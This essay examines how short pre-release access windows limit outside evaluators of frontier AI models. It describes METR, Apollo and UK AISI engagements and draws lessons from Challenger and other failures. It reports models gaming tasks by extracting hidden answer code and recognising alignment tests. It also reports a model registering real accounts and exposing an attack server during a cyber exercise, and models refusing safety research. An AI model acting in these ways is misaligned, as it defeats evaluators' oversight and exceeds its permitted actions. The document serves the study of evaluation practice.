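# Short access windows for outside evaluators and their weight in frontier AI release decisions

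## How outside testing before a model's release works

Before a company releases a frontier AI model (a general-purpose model at or close to the best that exists), it often lets outside evaluators test the model. These evaluators include nonprofits, firms and government institutes. They look for abilities that could do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks, and for unwanted tendencies, such as deceiving the people who run the model. Developers also test their own models, and the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, says outside assessments can complement this internal work but cannot replace it.

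### The evaluators

METR (pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task over many steps. It wants to know whether developers are on track to lose control of them. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. To calculate it, METR times human experts on a set of software tasks and runs the agent on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That is how long the tasks take human experts, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses a lot of free model access from them.

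Apollo Research tests for scheming, which is roughly a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not give it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes one such test, on GPT-5.5. Apollo built a situation in which the model could infer that high scores might block its deployment, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. The model did not, but Apollo also read its written reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of those samples that it had recognised an alignment test. Apollo found no such signs in the comparison samples. This recognition makes the good score weaker evidence, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside one.

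OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) names two more specialised evaluators: SecureBio, whose Virology Capabilities Test covers knowledge relevant to work with viruses, and Irregular, which tests models for skill at cyberattacks.

Governments also test models before release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began building its evaluation team in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. It tests for cyber capabilities, tries to break models' safeguards, and has examined models for misalignment, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the federal standards agency NIST and concentrates on national security. CAISI announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them,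 as MeriTalk reported. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

Red-teaming and reviews of a developer's methods resemble this kind of outside testing but differ from it. In red-teaming, a developer typically invites people with relevant expertise to probe a model freely. According to the blog AI Lab Watch, each red-teamer spends about 10 hours, whereas an evaluation team has spent about 10,000 hours building its standard tests. Outsiders can also review a developer's methods without running the model. OpenAI arranged this for gpt-oss, its models with downloadable weights, where the concern was that a malicious user could retrain them for biological or cyber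 misuse. OpenAI ran the expensive retraining experiments itself. Outside assessors spent several weeks criticising the method, and OpenAI then changed parts of it.

### One engagement, from contract to report

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2026, is a good example because METR published an unusually frank account of the terms.

Outside testing starts with a contract. METR (2026) worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Under OpenAI's published sample contract terms, an unreleased model, its outputs, and anything the evaluator discovers by using it are confidential, and the evaluator needs written approval before publishing any of it. OpenAI also offers its assessors payment that never depends on their results, and some, including METR, decline it.

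METR, an outside evaluator, gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see the model's outputs. It also keeps the schedule and the developer's name secret. METR warns staff not to confirm that they lack access to something, because a few such denials would let a listener work out what they do have access to. Outsiders therefore usually learn of a test only after it ends.

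The developer then supplies a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one point in training, which may or may not be the version that customers later get. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual protections. An API lets the evaluator send prompts to the developer's servers and receive the model's answers without holding the model itself. OpenAI also provided the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), a guide to setting the model up in Codex (OpenAI's software for coding agents), and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

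Testing with protections off has its own risks. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cyber exercise on GPT-5.6 Sol with the model's cyber filters disabled and live internet access switched on. While trying to complete the exercise, the model registered accounts with real outside providers and made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet. OpenAI (2026) found no sign that any outside system had used the server, and said it would review how it handles requests to lower safeguards.

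Once evaluators have access to a model, they have to get it working. METR first sets up access controls and debugs whatever is new in the interface. It then moves on to elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and feeds results back to it) and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability.

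The meaning of a result depends heavily on elicitation. In one UK AISI cyber evaluation, which OpenAI cites, raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of that range. A low score may mean that the model can't do the task, or only that the evaluator hasn't found a setup in which it can. An evaluator who runs out of time before performance levels off should report the result as a lower bound on the model's capability.

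METR then runs the main test, in which the agent attempts each task in a separate, larger set six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. This would take a day if nothing went wrong, but the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to need repair, and METR has to restart. Afterwards, software and staff search the runs for cheating, and several people review each flagged run before METR settles the score. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, which is longer than some evaluators get. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists a window of three working days for UK AISI on Claude Opus 4.6.

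With GPT-5.6 Sol the search for cheating decided everything. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested on the same basic scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon then depended on how METR counted such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
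| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR regards its current tasks as unreliable for measurements above 16 hours, and it did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it. Part of the evidence that replaced the failed independent measurement therefore came from the company under evaluation. METR was open about this, and its conclusion may well be right, but this evidence is a different kind of support from a clean test result.

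A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and it has a "High" threshold and a higher one called "Critical".

The developer sees the results before the public does. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post. METR understood informally that they were checking for confidential material, not conclusions OpenAI disliked, and it changed none of its conclusions. METR added that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

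The developer then launches the model. R&D World reported that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of "trusted partners" on June 26, and METR's report carries the same date. A developer also publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards that often summarizes what outsiders found. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, OpenAI treats the model as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and as below High in self-improvement. METR's judgement about "Critical" therefore concerned a higher threshold than the one that determined OpenAI's own classification. Some cards also describe how the company made its release decision. The Claude Opus 4.5 card has a section on that process, and in the abstract Anthropic describes the deployment as "informed by" the testing.

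An evaluator can publish its report with the system card or well after it. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. It warns that significant time can pass between starting a measurement and publishing it.

### How the practice began

METR started as ARC Evals, a team within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Its leader, Beth Barnes, explained in *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023) that she wanted someone to check whether AI systems were safe before they were released, and preferably before anyone built them. That year the team tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, looking in particular for the ability to gain resources and evade human oversight without help. In March 2023 Barnes reported that the models could not do this, although they managed several of the steps involved, such as simple web browsing and getting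 people to do things for them. She called the testing "insufficient for many reasons".

One reason was that the team tested early versions of GPT-4 and never had the version that OpenAI released. It also could not fine-tune the models (train them further for a task). OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card that the released version was better at some of the things that had limited the earlier ones, including solving problems and handling long inputs, and that a reliable judgement would need further experiments on the final model. The reassuring result therefore came from a weaker model than the one the public got. In 2024 METR, by then an independent nonprofit, asked people not to say that it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. Its tests had been informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, and nobody had formally expected them to inform a deployment decision.

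In 2024 AI Lab Watch reviewed the developers one by one and concluded that METR had no standing arrangement to see models early, though many people in AI safety assumed it did. METR had run pilot tests on GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. AI Lab Watch listed current outside evaluation before deployment at both OpenAI and Anthropic as "Currently nothing". The only recent case it could find was Google DeepMind, which had apparently shared Gemini models with UK AISI, but with their safety training in place and no fine-tuning allowed.

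Developers had reasons to limit early access. It raises the risk of leaks, and Anthropic had said that working with METR took significant science and engineering support. AI Lab Watch accepted the concern about leaks but doubted the one about support, since it could not see why plain API access should be hard to give.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluations between March 2023 and August 2024. Since then, METR has produced eleven reports in partnership with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. In 2026, METR staff also began working inside developers for weeks at a time.

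*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025. Most evaluators had only the access that any customer has, while a select few got early access under confidential contracts that differed from case to case. Participation was voluntary, and evaluators depended on the developers' goodwill. Several of the paper's authors work at METR or Apollo Research, so they have an interest in wider access but also know these terms firsthand.

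Outside testing is far more regular than it was in early 2024, but its role in release decisions is much less clear. OpenAI writes that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, and the UK government credits its institute's findings with helping companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". Neither statement identifies a result that would have led to a different decision. METR cautioned readers against treating the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight". If METR's runs had been free of cheating and had indicated a model well beyond the state of the art, OpenAI might have held the model back on June 26, added safeguards, or gone ahead and let METR publish the result. For every test of this kind, it is unclear whether the results could have changed the release.

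## What makes a test finding a failure signal and not just a record

A failure signal is a finding that something may be wrong, on which somebody can still act. It has to meet four conditions:

1. The test can tell a flawed model from a sound one.
2. The result arrives before the developer has fixed its choice.
3. The result reaches someone with the authority to act.
4. At least one possible result would change what that person does.

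Otherwise the finding is documentation: someone records or publishes it, but it could not have changed the decision it describes. (A test that can't tell flawed models from sound ones might still sway a developer, but only as a coin toss could.)

The decision weight of a finding is how much the release decision would have changed if the finding had been different. Even a clean result has a lot of weight if a bad one would have stopped the launch. If the developer would have launched regardless, an alarming result has none. A system card gives the result and the decision but rarely includes what the developer would have done with a different result, so readers usually can't work out the decision weight from the card.

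### When a test is worth running

*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains that a medical test is useful only if its result is likely to affect how doctors treat the patient. In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer described a treatment threshold, the probability of disease at which a doctor with no more tests available is indifferent between treating and not treating. If a patient's probability of disease stays on the same side of that threshold whatever the test shows, even a very accurate test is useless for that patient.

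*DECIDE-Lab* (Allenbrand, 2026), a framework for choosing laboratory tests, sets out the proof that a test improves a doctor's decision only when different results lead to different actions. Before the test, the doctor picks the action with the best expected outcome. The result then raises or lowers the probability of disease, but the possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, average out to the old one. If the same action is best after every possible result, the doctor does exactly as well on average without the test. Even when the results would change the action, the gain has to exceed the cost of the test, in which Allenbrand includes delay.

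The same arithmetic applies to releasing a model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. Releasing it causes a loss of 100 if it is flawed and no loss if it is sound. Holding it back to fix it causes a loss of 15 either way and always removes any flaw. Without a test, the average loss from releasing is 10, which is less than 15, so the developer releases it.

If the developer adds a long test that catches 90% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models, the expected loss per model falls from 10 to 3.7. Among 1,000 such models, 100 are flawed and 900 are sound. The test flags 90 of each, so a flagged model has a 50% chance of being flawed. Releasing a flagged model would lose 50 on average, so the developer holds all 180 of them, at a loss of 15 each. The 10 flawed models that the test misses lose another 100 each. The total loss is 2,700 plus 1,000, or 3,700 across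 the 1,000 models.

A short test with the same false-alarm rate catches only 50% of flaws. It flags 50 flawed models and 90 sound ones, so a flagged model has a 35.7% chance of being flawed. Holding a flagged model still has a lower expected loss than releasing it (15 against 35.7). The developer loses 2,100 from holding flagged models and 5,000 from releasing flawed models the test missed, or 7.1 per model tested. This average loss is much higher than with the long test but still lower than with no test.

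Now suppose the results come late, when the developer has booked the launch and promised the model to customers, and the loss from holding has become 40. After an alarm from the short test, the average loss from releasing is 35.7, so the developer releases. It would also release after a clean result, so the short test no longer affects the decision, though it is as accurate as before. An alarm from the long test would still lead the developer to hold, because the average loss from releasing would then be 50.

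| Test | Chance that an alarm is real | Expected loss if holding costs 15 | Expected loss if holding costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no alarm possible | 10 | 10 |
| Short | 35.7% | 7.1 | 10 |
| Long | 50% | 3.7 | 8.2 |

With holding at 40, a test with this false-alarm rate has to catch more than 60% of flaws to affect the decision. Improving a test from 50% to 59% takes real technical work but would not change any decision. False alarms matter too. If the short test also flagged half of all sound models, an alarm would leave the chance of a flaw unchanged at 10%.

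Whether a finding changes the decision also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose the developer would bear only 25 of the 100 and the public would bear the rest. After an alarm from the long test, a developer that counted only its own losses would compare a 50% chance of losing 25, an expected loss of 12.5, with a certain loss of 15, and release. The alarm would not change the decision, even though the evidence was good, arrived on time and reached the right person.

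Nobody knows the real values of these numbers for a frontier model. Even in medicine, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how best to set the treatment threshold, despite several attempts to measure it. The example mainly shows that a test's worth depends on the decision it informs as well as on the test itself.

### Weak signals and preoccupation with failure

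In the example, the developer ignores an alarm that is too weak to justify a delay. People who study high-reliability organisations would be uneasy about that. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2015) draws on research into such organisations in aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity generation, where serious accidents always seemed possible but rarely happened. One of the habits it describes is "preoccupation with failure", which an earlier edition explains as treating any lapse as a symptom that something may be wrong with the whole system.

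Its main example is a controlled burn that a crew lit in New Mexico in May 2000 to clear 300 acres of hazardous ground. The inner edge of the boundary strip proved hard to put out, which suggested a more active fire than anyone had planned for. Around midnight the man in charge sent an exhausted crew home. At 3 a.m. he asked for 20 fresh firefighters, but the dispatcher said he couldn't approve the request and would have to ask a supervisor who came in at seven. The fire escaped that afternoon, and two days later high winds drove it into Los Alamos, where it burned 235 homes. The total damage was about $1 billion. Each sign of trouble had been weak and had met a weak response. The 3 a.m. request was a strong response, but the dispatcher lacked the authority to grant it.

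Weick and Sutcliffe argue that a problem is hard to detect but easy to fix early on, and later becomes easy to detect but hard to fix. In the release example, the cost of holding rises from 15 to 40 as the problem becomes harder to fix. The requirement that a result arrive in time is therefore less a deadline than a tradeoff, because an evaluator who waits for better evidence may get it just as the developer becomes less able to use it.

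In the example, a developer shouldn't halt for every weak alarm, because half or more of the alarms are false. But a strong response can also be further testing. In the late case, holding a model carries a loss of 40, and an alarm from the short test is too weak to justify it. If the developer runs the long test on flagged models only, and the two tests err independently, the expected loss falls from 10 to about 7.7. This is slightly better than running the long test on every model, because the second test clears most of the false alarms. The follow-up is worth doing as long as the loss from the pause is less than about 17 per flagged model. A short test can therefore be a useful first stage if the schedule leaves time for a second.

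This alertness is hard to maintain. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of Weick and Sutcliffe's ideas, quotes the psychologist James Reason on how difficult it is to stay uneasy about something that has not happened, or that happened long ago to somebody else. In an article for managers, Weick and Sutcliffe add that success makes people overconfident and suppresses opposing views. A developer that has released a dozen models without disaster is in this position. There is also a dispute about how much the advice helps. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* (2018) argues that research in this tradition oversimplifies the processes that undermine its own recommendations.

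### Checks that reassure

Some organisations arrange checks and then learn little from them. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made this argument about auditing in *The Audit Society*. He described an explosion of audits in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as auditors moved from company accounts into medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. He argued that political demand for accountability drove this growth, and that people came to expect more of audits than audits could deliver. An organisation that expects an audit learns to keep the records auditors want. The auditors may then check those records and the systems behind them while nobody looks closely at the work itself. The public is still reassured, which explains the book's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*.

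In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) says that auditing can add value and does not inherently subvert it. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers critics of the book with a model in which keeping an audit trail helps to shape the organisation. Something similar could happen with system cards. Once readers expect a section on outside testing, a developer has a reason to commission some whether or not it would act on the results. METR was guarding against this sort of false reassurance when it asked people not to say that it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude.

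A thorough check can also end up as documentation. Weick and Sutcliffe recount that in the summer of 2003, the compliance department at the American bank Washington Mutual reviewed 270 loans made by the bank's subprime lending arm and judged 40% of them unacceptable because of a critical error. The bank went on expanding its riskier lending. Its chief risk officer tried to limit loans that required no proof of income, failed, and resigned. When his successor warned of a regulatory downgrade, the chief executive replied, "I don't like to hear bad news." Regulators seized the bank in September 2008. The compliance department had distinguished bad loans from good ones five years earlier, but nobody at the bank was both able and willing to change course because of its findings.

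### The Challenger teleconference

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its seven crew members. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching. Their warning is a hard test for the four conditions, because it came in time and managers overruled it.

The engineers were worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, which harden in the cold. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. On the coldest earlier flight, the O-rings had been at 53°F, and hot gas had leaked past a seal and blackened the grease behind it. According to the Presidential Commission's report on the accident, Thiokol presented this evidence to NASA managers in a teleconference that began at about 8:45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended against launching with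 the O-rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he therefore couldn't recommend a launch. George Hardy, of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

At that point the warning had changed the decision. Thiokol's staff then asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about thirty minutes. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without the engineers, and at about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launch, saying the data were inconclusive.

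The data were thin. NASA's side pointed out that another flight had leaked at 75°F, which seemed to rule out temperature as the cause. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for delay, replied that the leak on the cold flight had been far worse, but he couldn't quantify the risk when asked. The evidence fell well short of proof, but it was good enough to raise the estimated danger.

NASA had time to act on it. The agency had called off a launch attempt that same day because of wind and could have called off another. But it had already delayed the launch five times, according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, objected that a 53°F limit might rule out flying until April.

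The warning reached only some of the people who could have stopped the launch. Thiokol's managers could have stopped it, because Hardy's remark had in effect given the company a veto. But the two most senior officials in the launch decision, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, never heard about the dispute. Mulloy and his superior called Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to discuss the booster recovery ships and did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the issue belonged at his level and had been resolved there. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that the launch would have gone ahead if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

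The warning failed because the standard of proof changed. Contractors normally had to show that they were ready to fly. That evening, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and Thiokol could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. The engineers could not have produced evidence overnight that met that standard. Their warning was a failure signal when they gave it, but by the time Kilminster's signed recommendation reached Florida, shortly before midnight, it was only a record of a concern. The standard that decision-makers apply determines whether any possible result would change their action, and they can change that standard in the middle of a meeting.

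NASA's managers remembered the evening differently. One told the Presidential Commission that the discussion had been thorough and professional, with full and open participation. Hardy said that nobody had been kept from speaking, and when Mulloy's superior asked at the end whether anyone disagreed, nobody answered. All of this may be true, but people can discuss evidence openly for two hours and still judge it by a standard it could never meet.

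A simpler case of documentation came a few hours later, on the morning of the launch, when an ice crew measured about 8°F on the surface of the right-hand booster, near its lower end. The reading came in time to affect the launch decision, but the crew did not report it because NASA's launch rules set no limit for surface temperature. The launch director, Gene Thomas, later testified that he would have expected the rules to include a 53°F limit, and that with that information NASA would not have launched below it.

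This is a reason to specify in writing, before a test, which results would stop a release, and a developer's safety framework can do that. But a written limit is weak if it is easy to waive. After a seal failed on an earlier flight, Marshall placed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger, and neither Moore nor Aldrich knew it existed.

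### The sceptical argument

Applied to outside testing of AI models, the four conditions suggest a sceptical argument:

1. Outside evaluators have too little time and access to produce evidence that separates a flawed model from a sound one.
2. Their findings come after the developer has settled on a launch.
3. Nobody has a duty to act on the findings.
4. The developer controls what outsiders learn, so nobody else can force it to act.
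5. Outside findings therefore only document releases that developers have already decided on.

The conclusion would follow if the evidence were worthless or always arrived after an irreversible choice, but in practice weakness and lateness are matters of degree. In the release example, a short test that came early was still worth 2.9 (the fall from 10 to 7.1), and a long test that came late was worth 1.8. Only the test that was both short and late was worth nothing. Pointing out that an evaluator had only a week is therefore not enough. A sceptic has to show that the two problems occur together and are severe enough to leave the best action unchanged.

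The lack of a duty also matters less than it seems to, because people often act without one. A developer may hold a model back out of conscience or fear of lawsuits or embarrassment. But an evaluator can't count on this, and the developer can change its mind under commercial pressure, as Thiokol's managers did when their customer was unhappy.

A developer that controls publication can keep a finding private. The finding can still change a release, and a private warning may even get a franker hearing. Secrecy matters most when the developer decides to ignore what it has learned, because customers, journalists and governments can't press it to reconsider if they don't know about the finding. I think the developer's freedom to both ignore findings and keep them secret is a more serious problem than the shortness of the tests, since extra weeks of testing wouldn't fix it.

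The premises describe real weaknesses, but they don't establish that test findings serve only as a record. Whether they do depends partly on what developers have done with the findings. The conclusion also assumes that release is a yes-or-no choice, but a developer can add safeguards, restrict the model to selected customers or monitor its use more closely.

Suppose that in the late case the developer can also release the model with extra safeguards, which add 10 to the loss but halve the harm from a flaw. After an alarm from the short test, the expected loss is 27.9 with the safeguards, 35.7 for an ordinary release and 40 for holding. The developer therefore adds the safeguards, and the expected loss across all models falls from 10 to 8.9. The short test now has some value, though it had none when the developer could only release or hold. The launch date is the same with or without the test,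 so an observer who looked only at the date would conclude that the finding had no effect.

A finding can also arrive too late for one decision but in time for the next, so whether it is documentation or a failure signal depends on the decision. Boisjoly saw blackened grease when he inspected the used hardware from the cold flight of January 1985. It could no longer affect that launch, but it was evidence about every later launch in cold weather. Likewise, an evaluator's report published weeks after a model's launch may be documentation for that model but a failure signal for its successor, because it can still change how the developer trains or tests the successor.

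## How long evaluators get and what can be done in that time

Sceptics first argue that outside evaluators have too little time to tell a flawed model from a sound one. The access dates for some models are public. miclchen collected them from system cards and evaluators' reports with an AI model's help, spot-checked the result, and refers readers who need certainty to the originals. The entries for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.6 match those originals. The dates for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

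### Documented windows

| Model | Launch | Evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | less than a week |
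| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days from first access to final report |

In seven of the eleven cases, the evaluator had eight days or less. CAISI had a one-week window for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

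The figures measure different things. METR had access to GPT-4.5 for seven days. It worked on GPT-5 for three weeks, and received its first checkpoint four weeks before launch. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported only that it did most of the work in a single week. An evaluator that gets a model seven days before launch may spend far fewer than seven days testing it.

The list may not be representative, because evaluators and developers often don't state how long testing lasted. METR described its access to GPT-5.6 Sol in detail but gave no duration. Google DeepMind reported only that outside groups had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in 2024. The list could be biased toward longer or shorter windows, since a developer might keep quiet about an embarrassingly short one or not think to mention a long one. Outsiders have also tested other models since the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6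 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions tests by METR.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing, and OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* covered METR's remarks that month on o3 and o4-mini. METR had tested them "in a relatively short time" and only with simple agent scaffolds, and it expected more elicitation to raise the scores. However, METR's documented windows on OpenAI models lengthened over this period, from six days for o1-preview to seven for GPT-4.5, at least fifteen for o3 and three weeks for GPT-5. These figures don't refute the Financial Times report, because they cover only one evaluator and leave out OpenAI's own testing, but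 they suggest that METR's windows were already short before anyone complained about cuts.

Evaluators also need to deliver results early enough for the developer to act on them. METR stopped testing o1-preview three days before launch. It gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before launch. It sent OpenAI a draft report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 14, 2025, five days before the publication date in METR's *Evaluation reports*. OpenAI had more time with GPT-6.2 Astra, because SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days after it got access, 18 days before launch.

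### What uses up the days

A week is too short, even though METR's main test takes about a day if nothing goes wrong. METR's experience with o1-preview mostly explains why.

METR received the smaller o1-mini on August 28, 2024 and o1-preview on September 3, and stopped testing both on September 9. They were the first models OpenAI released that reason at length before answering, and METR's agent software suited them poorly at first. A little work on that software improved their performance substantially. Even then, many of the failures looked like ones that METR might have prevented by fixing something in the set-up. METR also thought the models reasoned and planned well, which made the low scores harder to believe.

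METR reported that neither model exceeded the best public model it had tested, but that it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities. The missing upper bound matters more than the score for a release decision, because the developer needs to rule out dangerous abilities.

The slow part is finding out why a run failed. An evaluator reads the transcript, decides whether the model lacked the ability or the task was at fault, changes the task or the scaffold, and runs the test again. The next transcript may reveal another fault that the first fault had hidden. More computers don't speed this up much, because each step depends on the last.

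In November 2025 METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and later published a dated log of the work. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 11 OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was the final one. The next day it said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. Except for some results on the early checkpoint, everything in METR's report dates from after this notice, and METR sent OpenAI a draft on November 14. That draft therefore relied on about two days of usable runs, although METR describes the evaluation as taking two weeks.

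The early checkpoint was still useful to METR. Staff read its failed runs and found seven problematic tasks, some ambiguous and others requiring something that METR's agent couldn't do. Excluding them raised the estimate of the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Staff also used another AI model to search 385 runs for cheating. It flagged 27, and staff read them and confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the estimate to about 3 hours 50 minutes. None of these corrections changed METR's conclusion, but METR couldn't have known that before doing the work.

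METR left some checks incomplete. It wanted to know whether the model would perform better with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, but infrastructure problems kept it from running that scaffold on the same set of tasks. It checked the written reasoning from only 81 runs for signs of deliberate underperformance, and hoped to cover all its main runs in future evaluations.

METR did reach an upper bound this time. It extrapolated the trend aggressively and judged that OpenAI's models would stay below a 20-hour time horizon for the next six months, unless progress departed sharply from that trend. It considered a 20-hour horizon too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying.

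The extra few days probably mattered less than how familiar the model was. METR had tested GPT-5 that summer, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a modest step beyond it. OpenAI had also answered METR's questions about how it trained the model. Performance improved little after the first 5 million tokens of a 32-million-token budget, which made it less likely that the model was much more capable than METR's tests showed. With o1-preview, METR had to work out how to test a new kind of model during the access window.

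*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that windows of one to three weeks often reveal only obvious vulnerabilities, and that evaluators with so little time usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones, build special scaffolds or rerun failed tests. METR's rerun on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a partial exception, but it used tests METR already had. Designing a new test takes much longer, as Apollo found a few months later.

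### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and another the following Monday. Anthropic launched the model on Thursday, February 5. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest.

In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment. But the model's reasoning often included remarks that it was probably in a test, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of alignment, as with GPT-5.5.

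Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6 without substantial further experiments. It expected these to take significant time to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. In a statement it co-wrote for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, Apollo asks readers not to count the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

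This was more useful to readers than a clean result would have been. Apollo could truthfully have reported finding no egregious misalignment, which many people would have taken as reassurance from a respected evaluator. But the launch went ahead without the assessment, ten days after Apollo received the second checkpoint.

The short window was only part of the problem. Another two weeks of the same tests would have produced more transcripts in which the model behaved well and mentioned the test. Apollo needed time to build different tests, and then access to the model to check whether it recognised those too. Apollo could build some of them between releases, using models that are already public. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said after the launch that it was getting harder to distinguish a genuinely aligned model from one that was responding to the test, and that Apollo was working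 on measures less vulnerable to this.

Anthropic wrote that it remained interested in testing with Apollo and others. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worried that Anthropic was interested only in testing that could fit into three days.

UK AISI had the same problem with the same model, and chose to publish its findings with caveats. In its three working days, it looked for signs that the model would sabotage AI safety research and found none. It also found that the model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Claude Opus 4.5. UK AISI tested an early snapshot, but later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model.

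Mowshowitz objected that three days allows only limited automated tests. That is probably right, but such tests can measure common behaviour quite well. With even a hundred runs per model, chance would almost never produce a gap as large as 26% versus 60%. The sabotage finding is weaker. UK AISI itself warned that the model might sabotage research "extremely rarely", or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it.

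### The chance of seeing a rare behaviour

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, and that each run is independent of the others. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

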